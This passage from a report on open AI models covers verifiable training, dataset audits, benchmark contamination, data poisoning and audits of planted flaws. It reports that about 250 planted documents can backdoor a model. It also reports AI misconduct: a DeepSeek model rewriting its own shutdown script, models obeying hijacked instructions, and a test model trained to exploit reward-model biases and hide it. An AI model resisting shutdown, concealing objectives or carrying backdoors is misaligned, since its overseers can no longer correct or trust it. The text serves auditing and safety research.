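Neither Zingg and colleagues nor Donaghy and colleagues mention an outsider who has rebuilt a fully open model from start to finish, although both discuss at length whether anyone could. The Pythia study comes close, with 45 new training runs from public data and code. But its senior author, Stella Biderman, had led the original Pythia work, and the study deliberately changed the random seeds instead of repeating the original runs exactly.

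Other projects use the word "reproduction" more loosely. Hugging Face calls its *open-r1* project a fully open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1. Without DeepSeek's training data, Hugging Face can try to match the model's abilities but cannot check what DeepSeek did.

Snowball is a newer fully open model from Marin, a project that develops its models in public. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, says that all the information needed to reproduce it is on GitHub and Discord. Reproducing it would be expensive, because Snowball has 67 billion parameters and Marin trained it on ten trillion tokens. Feuer adds that very little high-quality data is public for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a program scores the model's attempts at tasks. Anyone who wants to rebuild a finished assistant, and not just a pretrained model, therefore depends on the developer to release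 that data too.

### How Open-1B makes single steps checkable

Gensyn designed Open-1B so that nobody has to repeat the whole training run. The run had 80,957 steps. In each step, 48 GPUs read a batch of text, worked out how the weights should change, combined their results and updated the weights. If an outsider can repeat one step exactly, many outsiders can divide the run among themselves. Gensyn took five measures to make this possible.

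1. **A fixed order of operations.** Gensyn's library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every chip and always rounds in the same places. Where chips behave differently, it imitates the least capable. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, for example, so the library makes all the others do so too.
2. **A fixed order of data.** The seed and the list of data files determine a single long sequence of passages. Adding GPUs changes which one reads a passage but not the step at which the model sees it.
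3. **A fixed way of combining results.** Each GPU's proposed changes to the weights enter the total in a set order, which a single machine can imitate later.
4. **Published fingerprints.** Gensyn published a hash for every step that covers the data, the weights and the proposed changes. It also released the dataset, the training code and a full checkpoint for every hundredth step.
5. **Replay.** An auditor loads a checkpoint, does the work of all 48 GPUs one after another on a single machine, and compares the resulting hash with the published one. An Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor will do.

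Gensyn tested this several times when engineering problems interrupted the run. Each time, it restarted the run from an earlier checkpoint and compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from the first attempt.

The method covers only pretraining, and the released model has had no post-training. Gensyn also took its training text from four existing public collections, whose compilers had done most of the filtering. An auditor can confirm that the model was trained on exactly these documents, but not how the compilers chose them.

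### What the method costs

Training took 29.5 days on 48 H100 GPUs, including about two days lost to failures and other engineering problems. Donaghy and colleagues report a fivefold slowdown compared with standard, well-optimised software, but that figure excludes hashing. With hashing on, Gensyn's cluster processed about 169,000 tokens a second, against 1,136,000 for the standard software, so the actual run was nearly seven times slower. Gensyn calculated the hashes on the machines' main processors and expects to remove most of the hashing delay by moving that work to the GPUs.

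Gensyn trained most of the model with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones because its reproducible 16-bit software was almost nine times slower than the standard kind. The 8-bit version predicted text slightly worse, and by the end of training the gap had reached about 0.2 nats.

Open-1B averages 25.4 on a set of ten benchmarks, and OLMo 2 1B averages 31.9. Ai2 trained its model on ten times as much text, so the gap does not show that exact reproducibility makes a model worse. Donaghy and colleagues attribute their smaller training set to the method's overhead and to limited resources. A developer with a fixed budget must also choose between a model that outsiders can check and one that performs better. A weak translator would serve the clinic poorly, even with a perfect record of its training.

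### How many steps an audit has to cover

At the usual 4,718,592 tokens a step, 400 billion tokens would take about 84,800 steps. Training took 80,957 because Gensyn used smaller batches at the beginning and larger ones at the end.

If the developer secretly used different data in one step, auditors who replay 1,000 of the 80,957 steps at random would have a 1.2 percent chance of picking the altered step. If the developer altered 250 steps, the auditors would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one, which is enough to expose the cheating.

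Sampling is thus likely to catch widespread tampering but likely to miss a single altered step. One step might be enough to insert a backdoor, because a backdoor may need only a few poisoned documents and an ordinary step of Open-1B's training takes in 1,152 passages. Later training might erase a backdoor learned in a single early step, but a dishonest developer could choose a step near the end.

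Auditors also can't choose individual steps as freely as this calculation assumes. To replay a step, an auditor needs the complete state of the model just before it, and Gensyn publishes that state only once every hundred steps. For a step in between, the auditor would presumably have to replay the steps leading up to it. Replaying ten full stretches of 100 steps would then be more efficient, and it gives about the same odds if the altered steps are scattered at random. But if the developer had packed all 250 altered steps into three stretches, the chance of picking one of those stretches would fall to about 4 percent.

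Certainty requires replaying every step. At the speed Gensyn measured on a single eight-GPU machine, one H100 would take about 2.4 years. A thousand volunteers with one H100 each could finish in a day, though most volunteers would have much slower hardware. They would also have to report their results honestly. Anyone can expose a false report of a mismatch by repeating the step, but a false report of a match may persuade others not to check it, so several unconnected people should replay each step.

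### The proprietary library

Open-1B comes closer than other language models to the free software ideal that a stranger can rebuild a program, yet Donaghy and colleagues call RepOps "proprietary" and do not say on what terms auditors may use it. Gensyn's licensing notes are more specific about its tool for running finished models, which contains the same kind of reproducible operations. Part of that tool's source code is under the MIT licence, a common free software licence, but the compiler and the reproducible operations come only as executables under a proprietary licence.

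If Open-1B's audit tool has similar terms, Open-1B fails the GNU Project's test, because users are not allowed to study and change an essential part of it. It would fail the FSF's criteria for the same reason, even if all its training data were free.

The licence also affects trust. An auditor who replays a step is using software from the company whose honesty is in question. If the library were rigged, everyone who used it would get the same reassuring match, as with Thompson's corrupt compiler. Someone unconnected with Gensyn could run a check like Wheeler's by writing a second library that rounds and adds in exactly the same order, and checking whether it produces the published hashes. Donaghy and colleagues explain the main rules, but the second library would have to follow the order of every sum in every operation, which is much easier to copy from source code than to work out from an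 executable.

Auditors will also need the right version of the library for as long as they want to check the model. When Gensyn changed how its tool for running models rounds in one operation, it warned that some older receipts might no longer verify and told users to check them with the old version. A free licence would guarantee that anyone could keep that version and pass it on, whereas under a proprietary licence auditors may depend on the company to keep supplying it.

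### Other ways to check where weights came from

Researchers have proposed several other provenance checks. The table compares them with step-by-step replay, drawing mainly on the assessment by Zingg and colleagues.

| Method | Cost | Strength | Whom users must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proof-of-learning**: a verifier repeats parts of the training and accepts a close match | Stored checkpoints and some retraining | Weak, because researchers have found ways to fool it | The developer, for any change small enough to pass as a close match |
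| **Zero-knowledge proof**: the developer proves mathematically that it ran the declared training | Too high for developers to be practical | Very strong in principle | Nobody in particular, if the cryptography and its software are sound |
| **Verifiable training**: an auditor repeats the training and must get an exact match | High for the developer and for the auditor | Exact for every step replayed, but shown only for models of about a billion parameters | The auditors and the makers of the replay software |
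| **Attested training**: secure hardware signs a record of the code, data and weights | Special hardware, so far practical only for small models and for further training of finished ones | Good if nobody can break into the hardware | The hardware's maker |

Proof-of-learning fails for the same reason as retraining. An honest repeat of the training never matches the original exactly, so the verifier has to allow some difference, and a dishonest developer can hide a change within it. Donaghy and colleagues object that such a check could miss a backdoor that needed only a few training examples.

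*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), by Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh, describes a different method of verifiable training from the one used in Open-1B. The developer calculates with more digits than necessary and records how it rounds the results. An auditor with a different GPU follows the same rounding decisions and gets the same weights. The extra digits slow down training, and the record takes up a lot of storage, although the auditor never needs most of it. Two competing companies could audit each other. The customer still has to trust the auditor, and a company that keeps its weights secret has to find an auditor it is willing to show them to. The method did not yet work for training spread across many machines, which is how developers train large models.

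Attested training avoids the need to repeat the training. When the training program starts, the secure hardware takes a fingerprint of the program's code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The program adds fingerprints of the data it reads and the weights it produces. If the developer changes the code or data later, the record no longer matches them. But attackers can sometimes infer or interfere with what happens inside secure hardware, so users have to trust its design as well as its maker. Zingg and colleagues expect the limit on model size to ease, because Nvidia now builds such protection into its GPUs.

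Attested hardware looks like the most promising of these for large models, because nobody has to run the training twice. Some free software advocates will dislike it, since they would have to rely on a chip they cannot inspect. But the alternative at present is to rely on the developer, who usually has more to gain from a backdoor in the model than a chip maker does.

A zero-knowledge proof would suit a model trained on patients' records, if the method ever became practical. The developer could show the records to an approved auditor and then prove to everyone else that it had trained the model on exactly those records, without publishing any of them.

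### Harmful data can pass every check

If a developer poisoned the data before publishing them, every method in the table would still report a match. Wheeler's test for compilers has the same limit.

Donaghy and colleagues correctly say that their audit can detect backdoors that use *undisclosed* data. They are less careful when they say that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" in the model. The auditor can be certain which documents the model was trained on, but would still have to find the biased or poisoned ones among more than 300 million and then work out what the model had learned from them.

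Zingg and colleagues also cite research showing that an attacker can poison a model merely by choosing which data it is trained on and in what order, even if no single document looks suspicious. An exact replay would not reveal the attack, because it would reproduce the same model from the same malicious order. They suggest that a developer could first publish a fingerprint of the whole dataset, then let a public source of random numbers decide which documents to use and in what order. Gensyn chose its own seed, 42, which is a common choice among programmers. Rigging a month-long training run by trying different seeds would be hard, but using a number that nobody could have known in advance would rule it out.

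The clinic's faulty translation model would also pass this check. Its developer meant no harm, and the bad translations were in the published data. If the rebuilt model matched the published one, the clinic's programmers would at least know that they were searching the right data.

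## What published training data has revealed

A provenance check can confirm that auditors have the right data, but that helps only if someone can find the faults in it. According to *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), one of Ai2's fully open models was trained on 3.2 billion documents. A person reading one every second without sleeping would need about a century to finish, so auditors search for particular text, examine a random sample, or compare the data with a list of known problems.

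### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to online images, each paired with a short description. The nonprofit LAION released it in 2022 for research, and companies used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In 2023 a researcher who saw keywords in some descriptions suspected that the images included child sexual abuse material. Fortune (2023) reported that a tip then led David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory to investigate.

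Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, relied largely on fingerprints to find abuse images. Child-protection organisations keep lists of fingerprints of known abuse images, and Microsoft's PhotoDNA software can recognise a picture that resembles one on a list. Thiel also used classifiers and searched for images similar to known ones. The researchers did not view the abuse images themselves. A Canadian child-protection centre confirmed the matches where possible, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the researchers examined more than 32 million entries and validated 1,008 images, which they thought was probably "a significant undercount".

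LAION withdrew the dataset and compared all of it with about 16 million fingerprints. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 suspect links removed, including Stanford's 1,008 (LAION, 2024). LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of those links were probably dead. But that limit covers only images the organisations had already catalogued, because the comparison could not detect others.

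Outsiders could not have done this with a closed dataset. The first clue came from the published descriptions, and the comparison required the images or their fingerprints. A developer with closed data can run the same comparison privately, as LAION recommends, but the public then has to trust the developer's account of the result. The lists were also essential, because only about one link in 5.8 million led to an image that Stanford validated. An auditor checking random samples would almost certainly have found nothing.

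The finding was also relevant to some closed models, because Google and Midjourney had disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B. Outsiders still could not tell whether those companies had kept any of the illegal images.

### Personal documents in CommonPool

Random samples work much better for common faults. CommonPool, released in 2023, is a similar list of 12.8 billion images and captions. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1 percent of CommonPool and searched the captions, and any text inside the images, for personal information. Their software produced many false positives, so they checked its results by eye. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences, social security numbers and children's birth certificates.

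To estimate the number of CVs, Hong and colleagues started with 3,634 images whose text contained words such as "resume". They discarded those that were illegible, obviously fake or not CVs, which left 805. For 168 of these, they found a LinkedIn profile or other public page that matched the CV in at least three details. The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so 168 CVs in the sample scale up to about 168,000 in the whole, and they put the range at 136,000 to 200,000. Some of the CVs disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

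CommonPool's curators supplied face-blurring software to protect people in the images. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 images and found 854 with human faces where the curators' detector had found none, which implies at least 100 million such images in the full dataset. The missed faces were smaller and darker on average and seemed younger, so the blurring may protect some groups less than others, although poor image quality could explain part of the difference.

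Hong and colleagues also found a broader bias in their audit. When they searched for the names of 48,000 famous people, most of the mentions were of Americans and Britons. An image generator trained on such data would probably draw an American senator better than a Kenyan one.

With closed data, outsiders could at best get a model to repeat fragments it had memorised. A fragment can prove that a private document was in the data, but it gives little indication of how many others there were. The evidence is disappearing even for CommonPool, where 21.4 percent of the sampled links no longer worked by April 2025.

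Publishing training data lets auditors measure the harm from private documents in it, but it also adds to that harm by making the documents easier to find.

### Test questions in the training data

Researchers call a benchmark contaminated if its test questions were in a model's training data, because the model may then repeat memorized answers instead of solving the problems.

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made 46 terabytes of web text searchable with an index less than half the size of the text. Building the index would take a single large server 50 days, and a search takes seconds. They searched the text for items from 24 benchmarks and counted an item as contaminated if at least 80 percent of its 50-character stretches appeared somewhere in a collection. The table gives the percentage of contaminated items for five of the benchmarks.

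| Benchmark | The Pile (text to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Web crawl of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad exam) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In DCLM-baseline, a dataset for training language models, about 83 percent of the benchmark items found in the data came with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format. A developer may still remove these items before training, but outsiders can check this only if the developer publishes the final, filtered data.

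Exact searches miss reworded questions. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a search that also allows for substituted, added and missing words. The search found contamination that earlier tools had overlooked. It searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds, though its index takes up more than 21 terabytes.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in quite different words, which makes them harder to detect. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1 percent of its pretraining data. Software first picked out the passages closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model then judged whether they were equivalent. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set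 of basic programming exercises, and for 76 percent of the problems from the CodeForces programming competitions. When they applied Ai2's own filter to these duplicates, it removed less than 6 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1 percent of the MBPP ones.

Those results depend on a broad definition of "equivalent" that includes training examples posing a more general version of the test problem. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for code to flatten a nested list, and it would not be cheating for a programmer to practise that task before an exam.

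But practice of this kind can make a score misleading. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on reworded copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on those questions and on the half it had not seen. Accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points when reworded questions made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples. Olmo 3 did not improve on a related test, though it did little better than guess there anyway. The experiment does not show that Olmo 3's published MuSR score was too high, because the search had found no MuSR-like questions in the data it covered.

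The most damaging finding is that one of Olmo 3's post-training datasets contained, word for word, at least 49.5 percent of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which Ai2 reports its scores. Ai2 has since corrected the mistake. If it had kept the data closed, outsiders would have had no good way to discover the overlap and no particular reason to doubt the score.

### Testing for contamination without the data

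Researchers have also tried to detect contamination in closed models. A membership test estimates from a model's responses or weights whether its training data included a given text. Zingg and colleagues report that such tests are generally weak for large general-purpose models, that access to the weights improves them only slightly, and that they work better on data used for later fine-tuning.

Tests of whether a model was trained on a particular text depend on open data, because researchers can measure a test's accuracy only on models whose training text they know. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) tried its method on 11 models, including versions of Pythia and OLMo, for this reason. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) could measure accuracy this way using Pythia and scientific papers. Its experiments on books had to rely on the assumption that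 models had been trained on 105 classic books published by 2021 and not on 60 published in 2023. It is a guess that any particular one of the older books was in the training data, though the assumption about the newer books is safe for a model trained before 2023.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

OLMoTrace, a free tool from Ai2, compares an Olmo model's answer with all of the model's training data, including the post-training data. Users can use it to investigate where a strange answer may have come from.

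1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, which tend to be long or to contain rare words.
3. For each of these, it retrieves up to ten documents that contain it.
4. It merges stretches that overlap and extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how much they have in common with the whole conversation, then highlights the matching words in the answer.

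The tool takes about 4.5 seconds to process a typical answer. Ai2 prepared an index that sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows it, so the tool can look up a phrase the way a reader finds a word in a dictionary.

Liu and colleagues describe a competition maths problem that Olmo solved correctly. One line of Olmo's calculation appeared verbatim in the post-training data, so a user who had taken that line as evidence of original reasoning would have reason to reconsider.

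A match shows that the words were in the data and that the model could have learned them there but, as Liu and colleagues warn, not that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned the phrase from many other documents, or put it together from common words. Influence functions estimate how much each training example affected an answer, but they take far too much computation for trillions of tokens. Training models with and without the suspect documents would test this more directly, but it also takes a lot of computation.

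The lack of a match doesn't rule out the training data as the source either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on fragments of seven tokens but did much worse on fragments of more than 15, because every changed name interrupts the match.

OLMoTrace probably wouldn't find the cause of the clinic's problem either. If the translation model turns "do not take these tablets before your scan" into "take these tablets before your scan", the tool may find the second sentence in hundreds of leaflets where it is correct. The programmers would do better to search the training data for pairs in which the original contains "not" and the translation has no equivalent. They could write that search in an afternoon, but only because they already know what the fault looks like.

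### Planted documents

An attacker who plants documents in training data wants nobody to know what to look for. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked how many documents an attacker would need to plant. Earlier researchers had assumed the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

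Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The documents were designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a harmless backdoor. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

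The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The largest models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share is therefore

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016,

or 0.00016 percent, which is about one token in 620,000.

A sample like the one from CommonPool would be nearly useless against this. If auditors read a random 0.1 percent of the documents, they would have only a 22 percent chance of picking at least one of the 250, and would then have to recognise it. These documents end in gibberish, which a reader would notice, but a real attacker would have good reason to make them less conspicuous. Auditors also cannot use a list of fingerprints, as Thiel did, because an undiscovered backdoor would not be on any list.

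The experiments used a simple backdoor, and even the largest model was small by current standards. In a separate test on a Pythia model, further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

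Screening each document for harmful content may not be enough. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that poisoned data that has little effect alone can produce a backdoor as part of a larger dataset.

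Open data are more useful once someone suspects a problem. If users notice that a model behaves oddly after a certain phrase, an auditor can search the data with a tool like Infini-gram mini and, within seconds, find every document that contains the phrase. If the data are closed, only the developer can run that search, and the developer may have planted the documents.

### Traits inherited from other models

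A model can pick up traits from another model's text even when the text shows no visible sign of them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues that showed this. The experimenters told one model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the three-digit numbers from its output, so an auditor reading the training data would have seen nothing else. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal.

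Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model, using a common method called LoRA that takes relatively little computing power, but disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on how the conversation opened. In one set of tests, the model mentioned wolves in about 50 percent of its answers, up from 9 percent, when given the same standing instructions as in the training examples, but in only 13 percent without those instructions.

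This makes numbers an unreliable way for a trait to spread, but it doesn't rule out the danger. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several of OpenAI's models. Because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, Nief and colleagues could not test whether their explanation covers those models. Generated text can also pass on faults that an auditor can find by reading it, such as a habit of dropping "not".

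### What a description would have revealed

If the data are public, auditors could have done most of this work from the kind of description the OSAID requires, because it says where to get the data. If the data can't be shared, auditors have only the description to work from.

Some faults in training data can be identified from a description of its sources, without reading the data itself. The Pile, the open dataset behind Pythia, included Books3, a collection of pirated books. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the Pile went offline after criticism and was replaced by the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text in the public domain or under open licences.

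For other faults, a description of the data might have misled people. After the Stanford findings, LAION (2023) pointed out that it had published "rigorous filters" against illegal content before releasing its datasets. 404 Media reported that LAION's leaders had discussed in public chats the possibility of abuse images, but a reader of the official account would have been reassured. CommonPool's curators were more candid and warned that sensitive data were "highly likely". They also reported that their face detector missed nearly one face in ten in their own comparison, so a careful reader could have guessed that many faces would remain visible.

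The table estimates what auditors would have learned about each fault from an honest description alone.

| Fault | What a description would have revealed | What it would have left out |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse images in LAION-5B | The images came from the open web and had passed a filter | The filter had missed some |
| Personal documents in CommonPool | Sensitive data were likely, and the blurring was imperfect | Which documents, and how many |
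| Pirated books in the Pile | Almost everything, if it named the source | Individual titles |
| Test puzzles in Olmo 3's data | Ai2 had tried to remove test questions | Half of ZebraLogic was still there |
| Broad bias | The main languages and countries of the sources | How often particular groups appear |
| Planted documents | Strangers could have contributed text | The documents themselves |
| Inherited traits | Which model wrote the text | Faults visible in the text |

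When a model inherits traits from another model that generated its training data, a description of the data could be more useful than the data itself. This is the only such case. An auditor can't identify the traits by reading a page of generated numbers, but knowing which model produced the numbers suggests which traits to test for.

Most of the faults found in open data were accidents, and the developers had usually tried to prevent them. An honest description of the data would have recorded those attempts without revealing that they had failed, so the case for publishing the data itself is strongest here. None of these audits found a backdoor that someone had hidden in a published dataset. Such tampering may be rare, or the audits may be unable to detect it.

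## What access to the weights has revealed

Most open-weight models come without their training data, so outsiders looking for faults have to examine the finished model. They can prompt it and study its output, as they can with a closed model, but with the weights they can also look at what happens inside the model as it produces that output.

### What the weights settle by themselves

Someone who runs a model on their own computers knows which model they are using, and the developer cannot change or withdraw it. Customers of a closed service can lose access to it. Zingg and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the US government temporarily restricted through export controls in 2026.

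In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run models on their own machines. Members valued open models for reliability, privacy and control. Some insisted that a model is open only if its data and code are public, but others accepted any release they could use.

Anyone with the weights can also test a model without asking permission. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the Chinese model and ran it on servers it controlled instead of using the online service of the developer, Z.ai. CAISI warned that tests run through such a service might give different results, especially on security. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up.

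Testers have less freedom before the weights are public. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot was due to release the weights. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of cyber tests. They estimated K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark, so that estimate is less certain than their estimates for other models.

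Running a model locally also keeps test questions secret from its developer, which matters because developers can train on questions they have seen. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on benchmarks it had chosen in advance, some of them private. DeepSeek had reported results that made V4 about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI estimated the gap at about eight months. On one private test, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent, although the two were level in DeepSeek's results.

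### What evaluations of released models found

The table lists findings from five government evaluations of Chinese open-weight models. A jailbreak is a request worded to get around a model's safeguards. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a security hole.

| Model | Evaluator and date | Finding |
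|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | CAISI, September 2025 | Agents built on it were 12 times more likely than US models to obey hijackers. With a common jailbreak, it answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, December 2025 | It agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, and 7 percent in English |
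| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | It was about eight months behind the leading US models |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Publicly available hijacking attacks never worked. It refused most openly malicious cyber questions but none of ten exploit-writing tasks |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts |

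All these findings came from giving the models tasks and recording their responses, which does not require looking inside a model. CAISI tested the American closed models through their developers' online services, and it could have put most of the same questions to the Chinese models that way.

Such a test can easily miss a problem. Auditors who had questioned Kimi K2 only in English would have found little censorship. The clinic with the faulty translation model will likewise discover the missing "not" only if its test letters include the rare constructions that cause the error.

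Safeguards are the main exception. Much of a closed model's protection comes from filters on the company's servers, which people who download a model do not get, so a realistic test of a downloadable model has to leave them out. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12 percent with them. About a week later, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval to release a model's weights, even if the model is already approved for its online service.

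Users can also remove an open-weight model's built-in safeguards by training it further or altering the weights that make it refuse. CAISI tried to bypass GLM-5.2's safeguards by prompting alone and did not test versions with the refusals removed, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

Evaluations based on answers can also leave the cause of a fault unknown. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports a test in which code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19 percent more likely to be hackable when the request said the program was for an American defence contractor. Alibaba might have trained the model to do this, or the model might have picked up the pattern from its training text. Alibaba has not published that text, so outsiders cannot search it for an explanation.

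CAISI is hardly a neutral judge of Chinese models. When it published its first DeepSeek results, the US Commerce Secretary announced that "American AI dominates". Anyone who doubts those results can download the same models and repeat the public tests, which is harder with a closed model that its developer may since have changed or withdrawn. But outsiders don't have the questions for CAISI's private tests and can't check the scoring.

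### Finding a flaw that someone planted

Nobody knows what an evaluation of a released model missed, because there is no complete list of its flaws to check against. Researchers get around this by planting a flaw in a model and asking other people to find it.

Anthropic organised the best-known contest of this kind, which Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The planted flaw involved reward models, which score a model's answers in place of human judges during post-training. Reward models have biases, and a model can learn to exploit them for higher scores. Anthropic's researchers trained a model on documents they had written about 52 such biases, most or all of them invented. They then trained it to exploit the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. A model with this flaw might add chocolate to recipes where it does not belong, or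 end an unrelated answer by recommending a film.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. The contest shows that auditors can uncover a flaw that a model has learned to hide, but four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helped. Anthropic had not published the model, so the contest did not test what happens when a developer releases weights to the public.

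*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents, which can repeat it many times without remembering the answer. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and use tools that show what is happening inside it. A single agent found the flaw in 13 percent of attempts. When Anthropic ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Anthropic had used this problem while developing the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

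Anthropic found that the agents' success depended on tools for looking inside the model and on searching its training data. Someone who audits an ordinary open-weight model can use such tools but cannot search the training data.

The public can now attempt a version of the problem. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same flaw in Meta's Llama 3.3 and released the result with its training data. They also trained the model to resist questioning. Two ways to get past such training are to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer, and to have it continue a passage about an assistant that behaves strangely. In the original contest, these methods revealed information about the biases in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of samples respectively. With the new model, both rates were close to zero.

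Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. One feature became active when the model exploited a bias, whether it was adding needless decimal places, recommending a film or urging people to vote. It also became active on the documents that had taught the model about the biases.

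This is a promising lead, but the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they found the feature by running the model on its own training examples. They were unsure whether the feature would have led an auditing team to the answer. It was also active in the original Llama, mostly on scientific and technical text such as chemistry terms, so an auditor could easily have dismissed it.

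### Which kinds of access helped most

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared the auditing tools directly in a larger experiment. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour in four ways, producing 56 models that rarely disclosed their planted behaviour when asked.

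An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and it could always chat with the model as well. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The table shows how often it succeeded with some of the tools.

| Tool | Looks inside the model? | Success rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | No | 35.5 |
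| Summaries of conversations by an automated tester | No | 30.9 |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | Yes | 22.3 |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer | No | 51.6 |
| Having the model write the user's next message | No | 53.2 |
| Having the model continue plain text, outside a conversation | No | 58.0 |

The three best tools did not use the model's internals. Much of their success came from a second AI model, which wrote many varied prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the tools did no better than chat.

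This weakens the case for publishing weights less than it first seems to, because all three techniques require more control than an ordinary chat window gives. A company can prevent its customers from writing the start of the model's answer or removing the conversation format, but it cannot prevent someone who runs the model on their own computer from doing so. The freedom to run the weights in unusual ways may therefore help auditors more at present than the ability to read them.

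Tools for looking inside models helped audit some of them. On the group that was easiest to audit, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2 percent to an average of 46.9 percent. On models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points. In one case, the agent had to discover that a model was biased against AI regulation. It succeeded in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 when it could choose the first words of the answer with the second model's help.

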